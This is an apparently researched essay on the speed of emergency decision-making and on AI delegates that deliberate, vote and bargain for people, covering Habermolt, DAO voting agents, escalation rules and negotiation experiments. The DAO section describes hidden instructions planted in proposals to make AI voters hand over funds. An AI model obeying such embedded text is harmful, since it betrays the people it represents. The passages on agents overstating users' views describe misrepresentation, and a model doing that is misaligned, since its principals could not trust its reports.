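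*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) estimates how the timing of these measures in the mostly rich countries of the OECD depended on each country's own situation, its level of democracy and what other countries had done. Stronger democracies acted later but were more influenced by other countries. Most OECD members adopted the same measures within about two weeks in March 2020, although their outbreaks were at very different stages.

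A government can decide faster by copying others, because it can skip much of the analysis and argument, but it may also copy a mistake. The result provides little evidence about dictatorships because nearly all OECD members are democracies.

*Democracy, Culture, and Contagion* (Frey, Chen and Presidente, 2020) uses Google's phone location data to measure how much people moved around in 111 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter lockdowns, but at the same level of strictness, people in more democratic countries reduced their movements by about 20% more. An order that people follow willingly can therefore achieve more than a harsher one. The data leave out China, the best-known case of a strict autocratic lockdown.

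Evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. *Democracy and COVID-19 outcomes* (Karabulut, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) found that more democratic countries recorded more infections but fewer deaths per infection. Both numbers depend on how much a country tests and how honestly it reports. *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jain, Clarke and Beaney, 2022) instead counted deaths above the normal level, which governments find harder to hide, and found fewer in more democratic countries. Democracies also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, so neither result proves that democracy saved lives.

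Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. But British ministers had the legal power to act that week without consulting voters. They delayed because they misjudged how fast the disease was spreading, a failure of orientation in Boyd's terms.

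China's government closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020, three days after officials publicly confirmed that the virus spread between people. Yet on 3 January the police had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about it. Censorship like this can make a government lose more time in noticing a danger than it saves in deciding what to do.

The studies suggest that democracies were somewhat slower on average and that speed was valuable, but that autocracies did not reliably get better results from being faster.

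### Getting the authority back

Emergency authority can outlast the emergency, as it has in Switzerland. During the 1930s parliament declared many laws urgent, which kept them from a referendum, and in August 1939 it gave the Federal Council full powers for the war. Parliament and the Federal Council kept governing this way for years after the fighting ended. In September 1949, 50.7% of voters approved an initiative to restore referendums on urgent laws, against the advice of both the government and parliament.

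Defenders of emergency powers would say a country can contain this danger with expiry dates, limits written in advance and courts, and the Credit Suisse rescue tested all three.

Expiry worked well for the loans. Swiss law ends this kind of emergency ordinance after six months unless the government has sent parliament a bill to replace it, and the guarantees ended sooner. But letting the ordinance lapse in September would not have separated two banks that had merged in June. Expiry also achieves little if the person holding the power can renew it. An American national emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents were still renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than 45 years later.

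Voters have more control over ongoing measures. They approved Switzerland's Covid-19 law three times between 2021 and 2023, with about 60% in favour each time. A no in the first vote, in June 2021, would have ended the law that September.

Limits set in advance worked only where the government couldn't rewrite them. The Federal Council added Article 5a on the day FINMA used it, so the ordinance hardly restrained anyone. The requirement for the Finance Delegation's consent did limit the government, as did the constitution, on which the bondholders later based their case. A report by the Federal Council discusses a proposal in parliament that would require the Council to explain, each time it issues an emergency ordinance, why the law permits it. Judges and voters would then have specific reasons to test, although officials would probably have to write them in the same hurry as the ordinance.

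Reviewers also need information while they can still act on it. The ordinance of 16 March excluded public access to official documents under the freedom-of-information law, according to *Ausschluss des Öffentlichkeitsgesetzes durch Notrecht* (2023). The government may have needed secrecy until Monday morning, since news of the bank's condition could have made the run worse, but that reason became much weaker after the announcement.

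Courts are independent but slow. In February 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a hospital group's claim for 15.7 million francs over a ban on non-urgent treatment in spring 2020 (Bundesgericht's *Verbot nicht dringender medizinischer Eingriffe zu Beginn der Corona-Pandemie*, 2026). Even a late judgment can make the next government more careful if it expects to pay compensation, but ministers who decide over a weekend don't pay it themselves and may have left office before the court rules.

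This suggests keeping the irreversible part of an emergency decision as small as possible. Credit Suisse needed cash and a buyer before Monday, and nobody could offer those provisionally. But the government could perhaps have frozen the bonds that Sunday and left parliament or a court to decide later whether to cancel them, as the lower court thought it should have done with the bonuses. UBS might have asked for a larger guarantee in return, because it would have been buying a bank that might still owe 16.5 billion francs. Even without a freeze, UBS, which completed the purchase in June 2023, was still waiting in October 2026 to learn whether the write-off would stand.

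## Habermolt and personal voting agents: AI delegates in collective decisions

Switzerland saved time in the Credit Suisse rescue by letting a few people decide for everyone. AI delegates might save time while still giving everyone a say, because people wouldn't have to be present. Each delegate learns what one person, its *principal*, wants. It reads proposals, argues and votes on her behalf while she does something else. If this works, a population could decide within hours without handing power to a small group.

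Habermolt, which went online in 2026, was the first public platform where AI agents deliberated for people. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT* how they built it and what happened when people used it.

### From an interview to a collective statement

A new user starts by chatting with her agent. The agent is instructed to keep the conversation natural, ask one question at a time and save anything it learns about her values. It saves this in its *memory*, a plain text document that it uses in every later discussion.

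The agent then runs on a schedule the user sets and checks the open discussions. It joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, and posts two to four sentences giving her opinion. She doesn't have to be online or even know that the discussion exists. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

The interview can influence the opinion it is supposed to record. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a parent discussing a ban on social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

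Once agents have posted opinions, any of them can propose a statement for the group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule determines the winner. Discussions have no fixed end, so the platform recounts the rankings whenever an agent joins or a user changes something.

When someone proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next run. An agent that ranked four statements in the order A, B, C, D therefore counts as preferring the new statement to C and D before the agent has read it.

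If every agent woke once an hour, a question could have opinions, proposed statements and rankings within a few hours of being posted. The winning statements that Low and colleagues studied took weeks to emerge, as agents took part on their own schedules. The software could support much faster decisions, but the study doesn't show that the results would be as good.

### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

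Habermolt uses the Schulze rule, which compares the statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. The rule is most useful when no statement does. Suppose nine agents rank three statements like this:

| Ranking, best first | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

Statement A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Whichever statement wins, most of the agents prefer another one.

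The Schulze rule settles this by comparing chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest link. A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so A has a chain of strength 6 to C. The strongest chain from C back to A is its direct win, with strength 5, so A finishes above C despite losing to it directly. A also finishes above B, because its direct win has strength 6 and the chain from B through C to A has strength 5. A therefore wins, and the rule in effect overrides C's win over A, the narrowest of the three victories.

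The rule treats the rankings as given. If agents have misread their users, it will accurately combine the wrong preferences.

### Opinions that sounded alike

When Low and colleagues wrote their paper, Habermolt's 159 agents had posted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. To see how much the opinions differed, the researchers used a program to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists within each discussion on a scale where identical meanings score 1.

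Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, at 0.649. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, compared with 766 that agents wrote alone. People who complete an interview may also have more distinctive views to begin with, so the interview may not explain the whole difference.

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all these agents had what Low and colleagues count as a substantial memory of their users, but the threshold was only 200 characters, about two sentences. Many users had probably never told their agents anything about the subject. In general, though, agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

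Using a wider range of models didn't help either. Some users ran their own agents outside the platform, presumably on various models, and these agents' opinions had a similarity of 0.747.

Agents may also become more alike as they talk. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own view during a debate.

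### Why a shared default can decide a vote

A model has a default answer to most questions, the one it gives when it knows nothing about the person it is speaking for. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe the result with a simple formula. On average, a delegate expresses

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where θ is what its principal wants, μ is the model's default, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as she tells it more.

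Suppose the members of a town want to spend 80% of a budget on road repairs, the model's default is 50%, and λ is 0.6. The delegates will ask for 68% on average. This average is the same for ten members or ten million, because a larger group averages out individual quirks but not an error that all the delegates share.

A shared default does more damage when a vote has a right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, large groups are reliably accurate only if their members' errors are independent. Suppose 1,200 people are each right 60% of the time, independently. If they cast their own votes, the majority will almost certainly be right, by about 720 votes to 480.

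Now suppose they send delegates, and 200 of these have too little information about their principals and vote for the model's default. If the default is wrong, the other 1,000 split about 600 to 400 for the right answer, and the 200 default votes tie the vote. If more than 200 delegates follow the default, the wrong answer will probably win. Once more than a sixth of the delegates follow the default, the group is therefore about as reliable as the model, however many people belong to it. For voters who are right with probability p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p), or about 29% at p = 0.7.

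If the model is right 95% of the time, such a group will do well, but no better than one person who asks the model, and the members' own knowledge will hardly affect the result. When a question has no right answer, the default moves the outcome towards whatever the developer trained into the model.

People could avoid this by telling their delegates more, but Chen and colleagues show why they may not. In their model, two people share a decision, and explaining their preferences takes effort. If both differ from the default in the same direction, each is tempted to explain less and rely on the other's delegate to move the decision that way. If they differ in opposite directions, each tells her delegate more, to stop the other from pulling the decision away from her.

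Choosing one expert agent to vote for many people would concentrate influence further. In *liquid democracy*, voters can pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable AI agent could collect votes from many users this way. It also reviews experiments in which people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the group did worse than if everyone had voted directly. Other work in the same review finds that delegation probably helps under realistic conditions.

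Giving each person their own delegate does little to avoid this concentration if the delegates run on the same model and know little about the people they represent, because a thousand of them would then act much like one delegate with a thousand votes.

### Popular statements and useful ones

Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's winning statements with statements produced by nine other methods, using ten of the discussions. Two AI models acted as judges. For each agent in a discussion, a judge decided whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a plain summary did. The judges also rated from 1 to 5 how easily an official could act on the statement. "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" would get a 2, while a rule with a named actor, a deadline and an audit would get a 4.

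| Method | Beat the plain summary (judge 1, judge 2) | Ease of acting on it (judge 1, judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Habermolt's statements were the most representative of the ten methods but quite vague. This makes sense, because a statement that names who must do what by when gives people something to object to. It is less clear how much representativeness a statement loses by being specific, since the first judge found a large loss and the second found hardly any. Neither judge consulted the users, so these scores measure one AI's assessment of how well another AI represented a person.

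Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winner to make it more specific. The agents would then need to rank the new version too, or the group would adopt commitments nobody had voted on.

Questions that force trade-offs may be better at revealing disagreement. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for invented people drafted rules for AI. The agents agreed at the first opportunity, and nearly everyone they represented was satisfied. When the researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, real disagreements appeared.

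### Few people corrected their agents

Habermolt's users can edit everything their agents write. Each week, the platform emails each user about the action by their agent that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 users whose agents had posted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one.

The other 83 may have been happy with what their agents wrote, or they may never have read it. Low and Duys think the stakes were too low for most people to check. If so, people might pay more attention when an agent is voting on their rent. But they might also be less engaged than Habermolt's early users, who, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, included Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

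The few corrections users made show what their agents got wrong. Some users toned down claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Habermolt's instructions may have caused the overstatement, because they tell the agent to open with a clear claim and never to write "however". One user couldn't understand the expert prose their agent had written for them. Another objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its new draft but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

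Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes afterwards. Its old opinions stay in every discussion it has joined until the user finds and edits them one by one, which takes more work if the agent has been more active.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study of agents for household energy decisions, suggests that people may also trust an agent too much because they helped to make it. The researcher planned to give participants and their agents the same survey and compare the answers. A delegation platform could similarly compare the principal's votes with the agent's on a few decisions a month, which would reveal errors the principal would not have looked for.

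### What counts as faithful representation

An agent can sound like the person it represents and still get them a worse result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines faithful representation by the outcome. Agents represent a group faithfully if its members can expect to like the final decision as much as they would have liked one they reached themselves. It measures unfaithfulness as the gap in how much members would like the two decisions, under whichever decision procedure makes that gap largest.

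By this definition, an agent doesn't need to copy its principal's wording, since a difference in style may not affect the result. But getting each remark nearly right isn't enough, because small differences can grow over several rounds of discussion.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person had written an opinion and then a critique of an AI mediator's draft statement, and the mediator had used the critiques to revise the draft. The researchers trained models to write the critiques in their place and kept everything else people had written.

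When an untrained model's critiques replaced those of a whole group, the revised statement was noticeably less acceptable to the members, judging by another model's predictions of their reactions. With trained models, acceptability fell little or not at all. This is encouraging, but the members had written their own opinions on the question under discussion, whereas Habermolt's agents often have to work out the opinions too.

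Judging a delegate by the outcome can also miss faults in large groups. If a vote ends 70 to 31, a single delegate that voted the wrong way made no difference, so it passes the test. Forty delegates with the same fault would have reversed the result if they had moved votes from the majority to the minority. Similarly, in the British data, replacing one person's critique changed the statement little, even with the worst model, because the mediator tended to ignore outliers, but replacing all the critiques changed it much more. Anyone testing delegates should therefore test them together.

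Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate group decisions, and say they do not recommend the agents as substitutes for people who are accountable for their decisions.

### Agents that vote in DAOs

DAOs, online organizations such as Beanstalk, are an obvious place to try delegates, because their members have many proposals to read and rarely vote. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving members personal agents that would vote for them and refer important matters back to them. He thinks the main weakness of DAOs and democracies is a shortage of attention, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. He calls the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, so he wants agents to help members govern rather than replace them.

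In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had already tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The AI read each proposal and the members' discussion, looked up similar cases and market data, and chose an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option got 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option got no more than 60%, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. The agent used GPT-4o mini, which is now very old. A current model would probably interpret the proposals better, but that would not necessarily help it predict close votes, which depend on what particular members want.

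The agent also wasn't anyone's delegate, because its instructions told it to choose whatever would most help the organization grow in the long run. A member who wants to limit risk, or to sell her tokens next month, might want the opposite. If every member used this agent, they would all vote the same way, and counting the votes would add nothing to the agent's choice.

Agents that read proposals also give attackers a new target. ForkLog's *Who Governs the Bots?* reports Buterin's warning that if an AI hands out funding, applicants will hide instructions in their proposals telling it to give them all the money. If thousands of delegates ran on the same model, one paragraph of hidden instructions might be enough to control a vote, whereas Beanstalk's attacker had to borrow about $1 billion to do so.

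### How people rated being represented

Anthis and colleagues also tested delegates with real people. They asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets for AI safety, using three methods. Each participant took part in one discussion themselves, sent an agent to another after an interview, and gave their views to an AI that wrote the policy alone. The other members of each group were AI agents playing invented people.

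On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, discussion through agents 6.9, and leaving the policy to a single AI that had interviewed them 6.1. They considered agents about as fair as taking part themselves, but most still preferred to speak for themselves.

Satisfaction doesn't show that the agents were equally effective. In 5,947 further discussions among agents only, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that the invented people gave. Agents that wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later got more of what their principals wanted. Running on Claude Opus 5 also helped, while agents on Mistral Large had less influence than those on the other four models.

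Each principal therefore has a reason to make her agent wordy and stubborn. Real participants also preferred pushier agents, and one complained that hers had been "steamrolled". If everyone gives their agent these instructions, nobody gains an advantage and the discussions get longer. A platform can limit this by giving every agent the same number of words and a random place in the order. Differences between models are harder to even out unless everyone has to use the same one, which would make the delegates even more alike.

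### The arithmetic of control

Suppose a delegate makes 200 decisions a day and gets 4 of them wrong. Its principal has time to review 5. If she picks them at random, she catches, on average, one of the 40 errors the delegate makes every ten days.

Now suppose the delegate refers five decisions to her each day, and these include 80% of its errors. She catches about three errors a day for the same effort. Her control over the delegate therefore depends mostly on how well the delegate, or a separate checker, can tell which decisions need her attention.

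Even if she always picks the right decisions to review, a large enough workload will produce more errors than she can catch. If the delegate speeds up to 2,000 decisions a day and still gets 2% wrong, it makes 40 errors, and she can catch at most five. If a population uses delegates to match the pace of an AI organization, the delegates' error rate has to fall as they speed up, or most of their mistakes will go through.

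A separate checker helps only if it has information the agent lacks. Habermolt's weekly email comes from an AI model that compares the agent's actions with the agent's memory of the user. If that memory is wrong, the agent and the checker will make the same mistake.

A group of principals is more likely than a single principal to notice a mistake that their delegates share. Suppose 1,000 delegates vote on the same 200 matters and all make the same mistake on one of them. If 90 principals each check five votes at random, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them checks the mistaken vote that day. Similarity between delegates makes group decisions less accurate, but it also lets one attentive person discover a fault that affects everyone. This helps only if her warning reaches the others before the votes take effect.

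### Knowing when to ask

A delegate should ask its principal when

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking.

If a mistake would take the person it represents an hour to correct and a question would take three minutes of their time, the delegate should ask whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This rule requires the delegate to estimate that chance accurately. A delegate that estimates its risk at 2% when the true figure is 10% will fail to ask when it should.

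Models have not been good at judging when to refer a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that they differed widely in how readily they did so, and that neither size nor design predicted a model's behavior. Many misjudged their own accuracy. In some families the smaller and larger models erred in opposite directions, so a principal's delegate might refer far more or far fewer decisions to her after an upgrade.

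The problem seems fixable, at least in simple cases. Models made nearly ideal choices when they had time to reason and were told the penalties for making mistakes and for asking questions, and training improved them further. But these tests used yes-or-no predictions with fixed penalties, while a voting delegate has to guess how much the person it represents would mind a wrong vote on, for example, a school budget.

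Sometimes a delegate also has to notice that it lacks a fact only its principal knows. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed for their tasks but let them ask a person for it. Leading models completed 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

The benchmark measures both how many of the missing facts an agent asks about and how many of its questions are necessary, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. In the example of the 200 decisions, the delegate referred 80% of its errors to its principal, and 64% of its referrals were errors. That would be a good result, and an agent that performs as badly as those in the benchmark would do far worse. Training improved agents' performance on the benchmark too, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task.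 Both tests date from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Four ways to share control

A principal can give her delegate more or less freedom. The main arrangements differ in how fast the delegate can act and which of its actions she can still stop.

| Arrangement | When the delegate acts | What the principal can still stop | If she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | After she agrees | Every act | Nothing happens |
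| Mandate with escalation | At once, except in cases it refers to her | The cases it refers to her | Those cases wait and the rest go ahead |
| Veto period | When the waiting time ends | Any act she notices in time | Everything goes ahead |
| Full autonomy | At once | Only later acts, by dismissing the delegate | Everything goes ahead |

Approval gives her the most control but saves the least time. At two minutes each, 200 approvals a day would take her nearly seven hours. She would probably start approving without reading, which would in practice give the agent full autonomy.

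Under a *mandate*, she sets limits in advance and the delegate acts freely within them. Buterin uses both approaches for his own AI agent. It can read his messages and email but needs his approval to send anything to other people, according to *Vitalik Buterin Ditches Cloud AI Over Privacy Fears*. He suggests letting agents that handle money spend up to $100 a day and requiring confirmation above that. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he calls his setup a starting point and warns readers not to assume it is secure.

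A spending cap limits losses even if the agent's judgement fails completely. An owner who checks her account once a week can lose at most $700 before she notices. Votes are harder to cap, because one vote can matter more than a hundred others. A member could let her delegate vote on routine matters and require it to ask about anything that moves money out of the treasury or changes the voting rules. Beanstalk's attacker got around a rule of this kind by posting a proposal that nobody could read, so the mandate should also require the delegate to vote against anything it can't inspect.

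A veto period, the personal version of a notice period, delays each act without reducing the overall rate of work, since 200 acts can wait at the same time. With a 24-hour wait, the principal could in theory stop any of them, but she still has time to review only five. The wait is most useful when other people or programs are also checking the acts and can alert her. Capponi and colleagues describe a similar period in some DAOs, where members can object or withdraw their money after a vote but before the decision takes effect.

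A veto period and an approval rule also have opposite effects when the principal doesn't respond. If the principal falls ill for a week, a delegate that needs approval does nothing, while one with a veto period carries out everything it planned. Silence will be common, given that 83 of Habermolt's 91 users never revised an opinion. A veto period is therefore unsuitable for irreversible acts unless somebody else can also stop them.

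Full autonomy is the only arrangement that always acts at machine speed, but a mandate comes close. In the example, 195 of the 200 decisions would go through at once and five would wait. Mandates could therefore let delegates close most of the speed gap, as long as the few decisions that matter most aren't also the ones with the shortest response window. If an AI organization makes an offer that expires in an hour, the delegate will have to reply before its principal has seen the question. She can decide in advance what it should do when she can't be reached, and for anything irreversible the safest instruction is to refuse.

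### Discussions that people miss

Many supporters of deliberation value it because people change their minds when they hear others' reasons. Someone who sends an agent instead doesn't hear those reasons. Low and Duys accept this, and add that people may lose the habit of arguing things through if software always does it for them. They also accept that being able to predict how someone would vote doesn't give an agent the right to vote on their behalf.

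The study by Anthis and colleagues gives a rough idea of the loss. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining a discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent, a fairly small difference. But they rated each process several times while it was running, so they were following what their agents did. A Habermolt user whose agent joins a discussion while she is asleep may never read it. Some of the change may also be ordinary inconsistency, because people rarely divide a budget the same way twice.

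Low and Duys reply that most people currently take no part. A citizens' assembly has room for a few dozen members, and turnout in DAOs is often below 10%. A tenant who has never attended a meeting loses no discussion when an agent speaks for her, and the agent may give her something to read afterwards. They want agents to represent people who would otherwise be absent, without replacing those who already come.

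This is a good reply for the tenant who never attends meetings, but it doesn't cover her neighbour, who used to go to every one and now sends an agent because it is easier. A platform can't easily accept the first tenant's agent and refuse the second's. If enough regulars stay at home, the agents will pass on opinions that their principals formed alone and no longer test against anyone else's.

One way to limit this is to have some people deliberate in person. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an assembly in Seoul where fifty randomly selected residents met to discuss climate policy. Other citizens submitted their views online, and AI helped them express these clearly, sorted the submissions and showed the assembly which views were widely shared. AI delegates could supply far more outside views, while the fifty residents would still have to listen to one another and could change their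 minds. The assembly would still be as slow as any meeting of fifty people, so a town could use it only for questions that can wait.

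## AI delegates that bargain and buy: a proposal and two experiments

AI delegates can also make deals for the people they represent. A deal has to suit only the people who sign it, unlike a vote, which gives everyone in a town the same result. So a thousand residents could reach different agreements in an afternoon without waiting for a common decision, provided their delegates bargain and shop well.

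### When a deal costs more than it is worth

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive because somebody has to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks personal AI agents could remove most of these costs.

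Suppose a plant's noise costs each of 1,000 residents $30, and stopping it would cost the plant $20,000. The residents lose $30,000 between them, so stopping the noise creates a net gain of $10,000. If meetings and lawyers cost $15 a resident, the bargaining costs $15,000 and the deal isn't worth making. If delegates can do the same work for 10 cents a resident, the bargaining costs $100 and leaves $9,900 to share.

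Who gets the gain depends on who holds the right at the start. If the plant may make noise, the residents could pay it $25 each to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off and the plant $5,000 better off. If the residents have a right to quiet, the plant would have to pay them at least $30,000 to carry on, so it spends $20,000 to stop the noise instead. The noise stops either way, but each resident is $25 richer in the second case. Krier accepts that assigning the right is a political choice that agents can't make. He also notes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because the farmer needs the money now.

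Krier gives examples of bargains more fine-grained than any a committee could arrange. Residents' delegates set a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the parent of a child with asthma asks for more. The truck's agent pays or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the delegates drop the price at once. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote so that rich people couldn't buy the outcome.

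Easier bargaining also changes which decision rules are practical for a group. A town council could stop the plant's noise by majority vote and charge everyone $20, including a resident who never hears it. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, people accept the risk of being outvoted like this partly because getting everyone's agreement takes so much effort. If delegates did most of the bargaining, a group could require more people's consent before acting.

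### Holdouts and free riders

Much of the difficulty of reaching agreement would remain even if communication took no time or effort. The plant needs $20,000, and 667 residents paying $30 each would cover it. The other 333 could pay nothing and still enjoy the quiet, so a delegate has a reason to report that its principal doesn't mind the noise. The residents could prevent this by making the deal conditional on all 1,000 paying. But then any resident could refuse to pay unless the others covered her share, and a delegate could make that threat without embarrassment.

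Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. If a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns the ten numbers into a single offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by entering their true minimum, because asking for too much risks losing the deal and can't raise an owner's own payment.

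This isn't true of every such club. If the honest minimums run from $2,000 to $8,000, the lowest price that satisfies all ten owners is $8,000. The owner with the $8,000 minimum could enter $9,500 instead, and if the developer can afford it, everyone gets $9,500. Honesty is safe only if members can't influence the price, as when the developer names a figure and each delegate answers yes or no. Even then, one stubborn owner could block the project.

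Krier would therefore charge people a percentage of the price they claim. At 5%, a resident who claimed $1,000 for noise that cost her $30 would owe $50. This should discourage exaggeration, but somebody needs the authority to collect the fee from people who would rather not join.

A neutral AI mediator could hear both sides' real limits in confidence and look for a deal between them. It would find some deals faster, but it couldn't remove every reason to lie. The plant, for example, could still tell the mediator that stopping the noise would cost $28,000. Economists proved in the 1980s that when each side knows only its own limit and a worthwhile deal isn't certain to exist, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal gets made without an outside subsidy.

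In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) predict that AI agents will make it cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. Agents could also make new kinds of market practical by checking identities and finding out what people want. But Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion and prices that are harder to understand, and they leave open whether people will be better off overall.

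Congestion is likely when making a claim costs almost nothing. If residents can demand compensation for 10 cents, the plant may hear from thousands of people who live nowhere near it. A reader commenting on Krier's essay gives the example of job applications, where the effort of writing one used to show that the applicant was serious. Now that AI can produce custom CVs by the hundred, employers find it harder to tell who wants the job. A refundable deposit on each claim would help, although it would restore some of the cost that delegates are supposed to remove.

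In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) model a market where buyers learn from earlier buyers' searches. Cheaper search helps buyers in the long run, but more informative search may not, even though each buyer learns more before paying. For example, if delegates ask caterers about allergies and available dates but the platform records only whether each caterer passed, later buyers can't tell whether a rejected caterer ignores allergies or was merely busy, so they may give up on a good one. More informative search can also weaken price competition, probably because a buyer who learns that only one caterer suits her has no alternative to use in bargaining.

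### The price of keeping control

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people would give an AI negotiator and what they gained by it. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player had private values for the colours, so a swap could benefit both sides. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each group played three games of nine turns.

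In each game the players could use one kind of help, always based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The *advisor* suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- The *coach* commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- The *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it.

Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, so they gave the delegate authority over one move at a time. The table shows each group's gains as a share of the maximum it could have earned. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI earned 53.7% of that maximum.

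| Type of help | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |
| None | 21% | |

By these figures, groups that used the advisor, and so kept the final say over every move, earned nearly 8 points less than groups that used the delegate, a gap of about a seventh of what groups earned without AI. Many players still thought control was worth having, and one liked the advisor because "I still have full control". However, the instructions hadn't told players how well the AI bargained.

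But the evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak. After a correction for testing three kinds of help, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in ten. The comparison with an earlier group of players adds some uncertainty too.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Those who used the coach mostly kept their original offers. But the filter doesn't fully explain the results. Accepted trades that began with the advisor's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 3.29 for the delegate's trades, and the two kinds were almost equally common. The larger difference was in the trades people proposed by themselves, which averaged 3.11 in games with delegates and 2.68 in games with advisors.

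The delegates' generous offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly. Or good bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves when the only help available was a delegate. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations but can't distinguish between them. If the second is right, being able to change the AI's moves hurt the players' results less than the table suggests.

Waiting for the AI also accounted for part of the disadvantage of keeping a human in control. The AI took more than ten seconds of a sixty-second turn to respond, so players with an advisor had less time to think about its suggestion. A faster model would reduce this disadvantage.

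The game also made a delegate's job unusually easy. Every chip had a fixed value, so the AI never had to work out what its principal wanted, a task at which voting agents often fail. Players met strangers for a short game, so they had little to gain from goodwill. In a real office, an even swap that earns slightly less may be worth making because the other person will remember it.

Zhu and colleagues suggest giving the principal a veto period, but warn that it saves little effort if she feels obliged to check every move.

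### A market where the first answer usually won

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves crispy flautas and has outdoor seating and live music. It searched a directory, chose which restaurants to contact and asked their agents about anything the listing left out. Those agents replied with messages and priced proposals, and the customer's agent paid for the one it selected. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A second set of tests used building contractors.

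The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open-weight models. When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, the strongest agents came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches.

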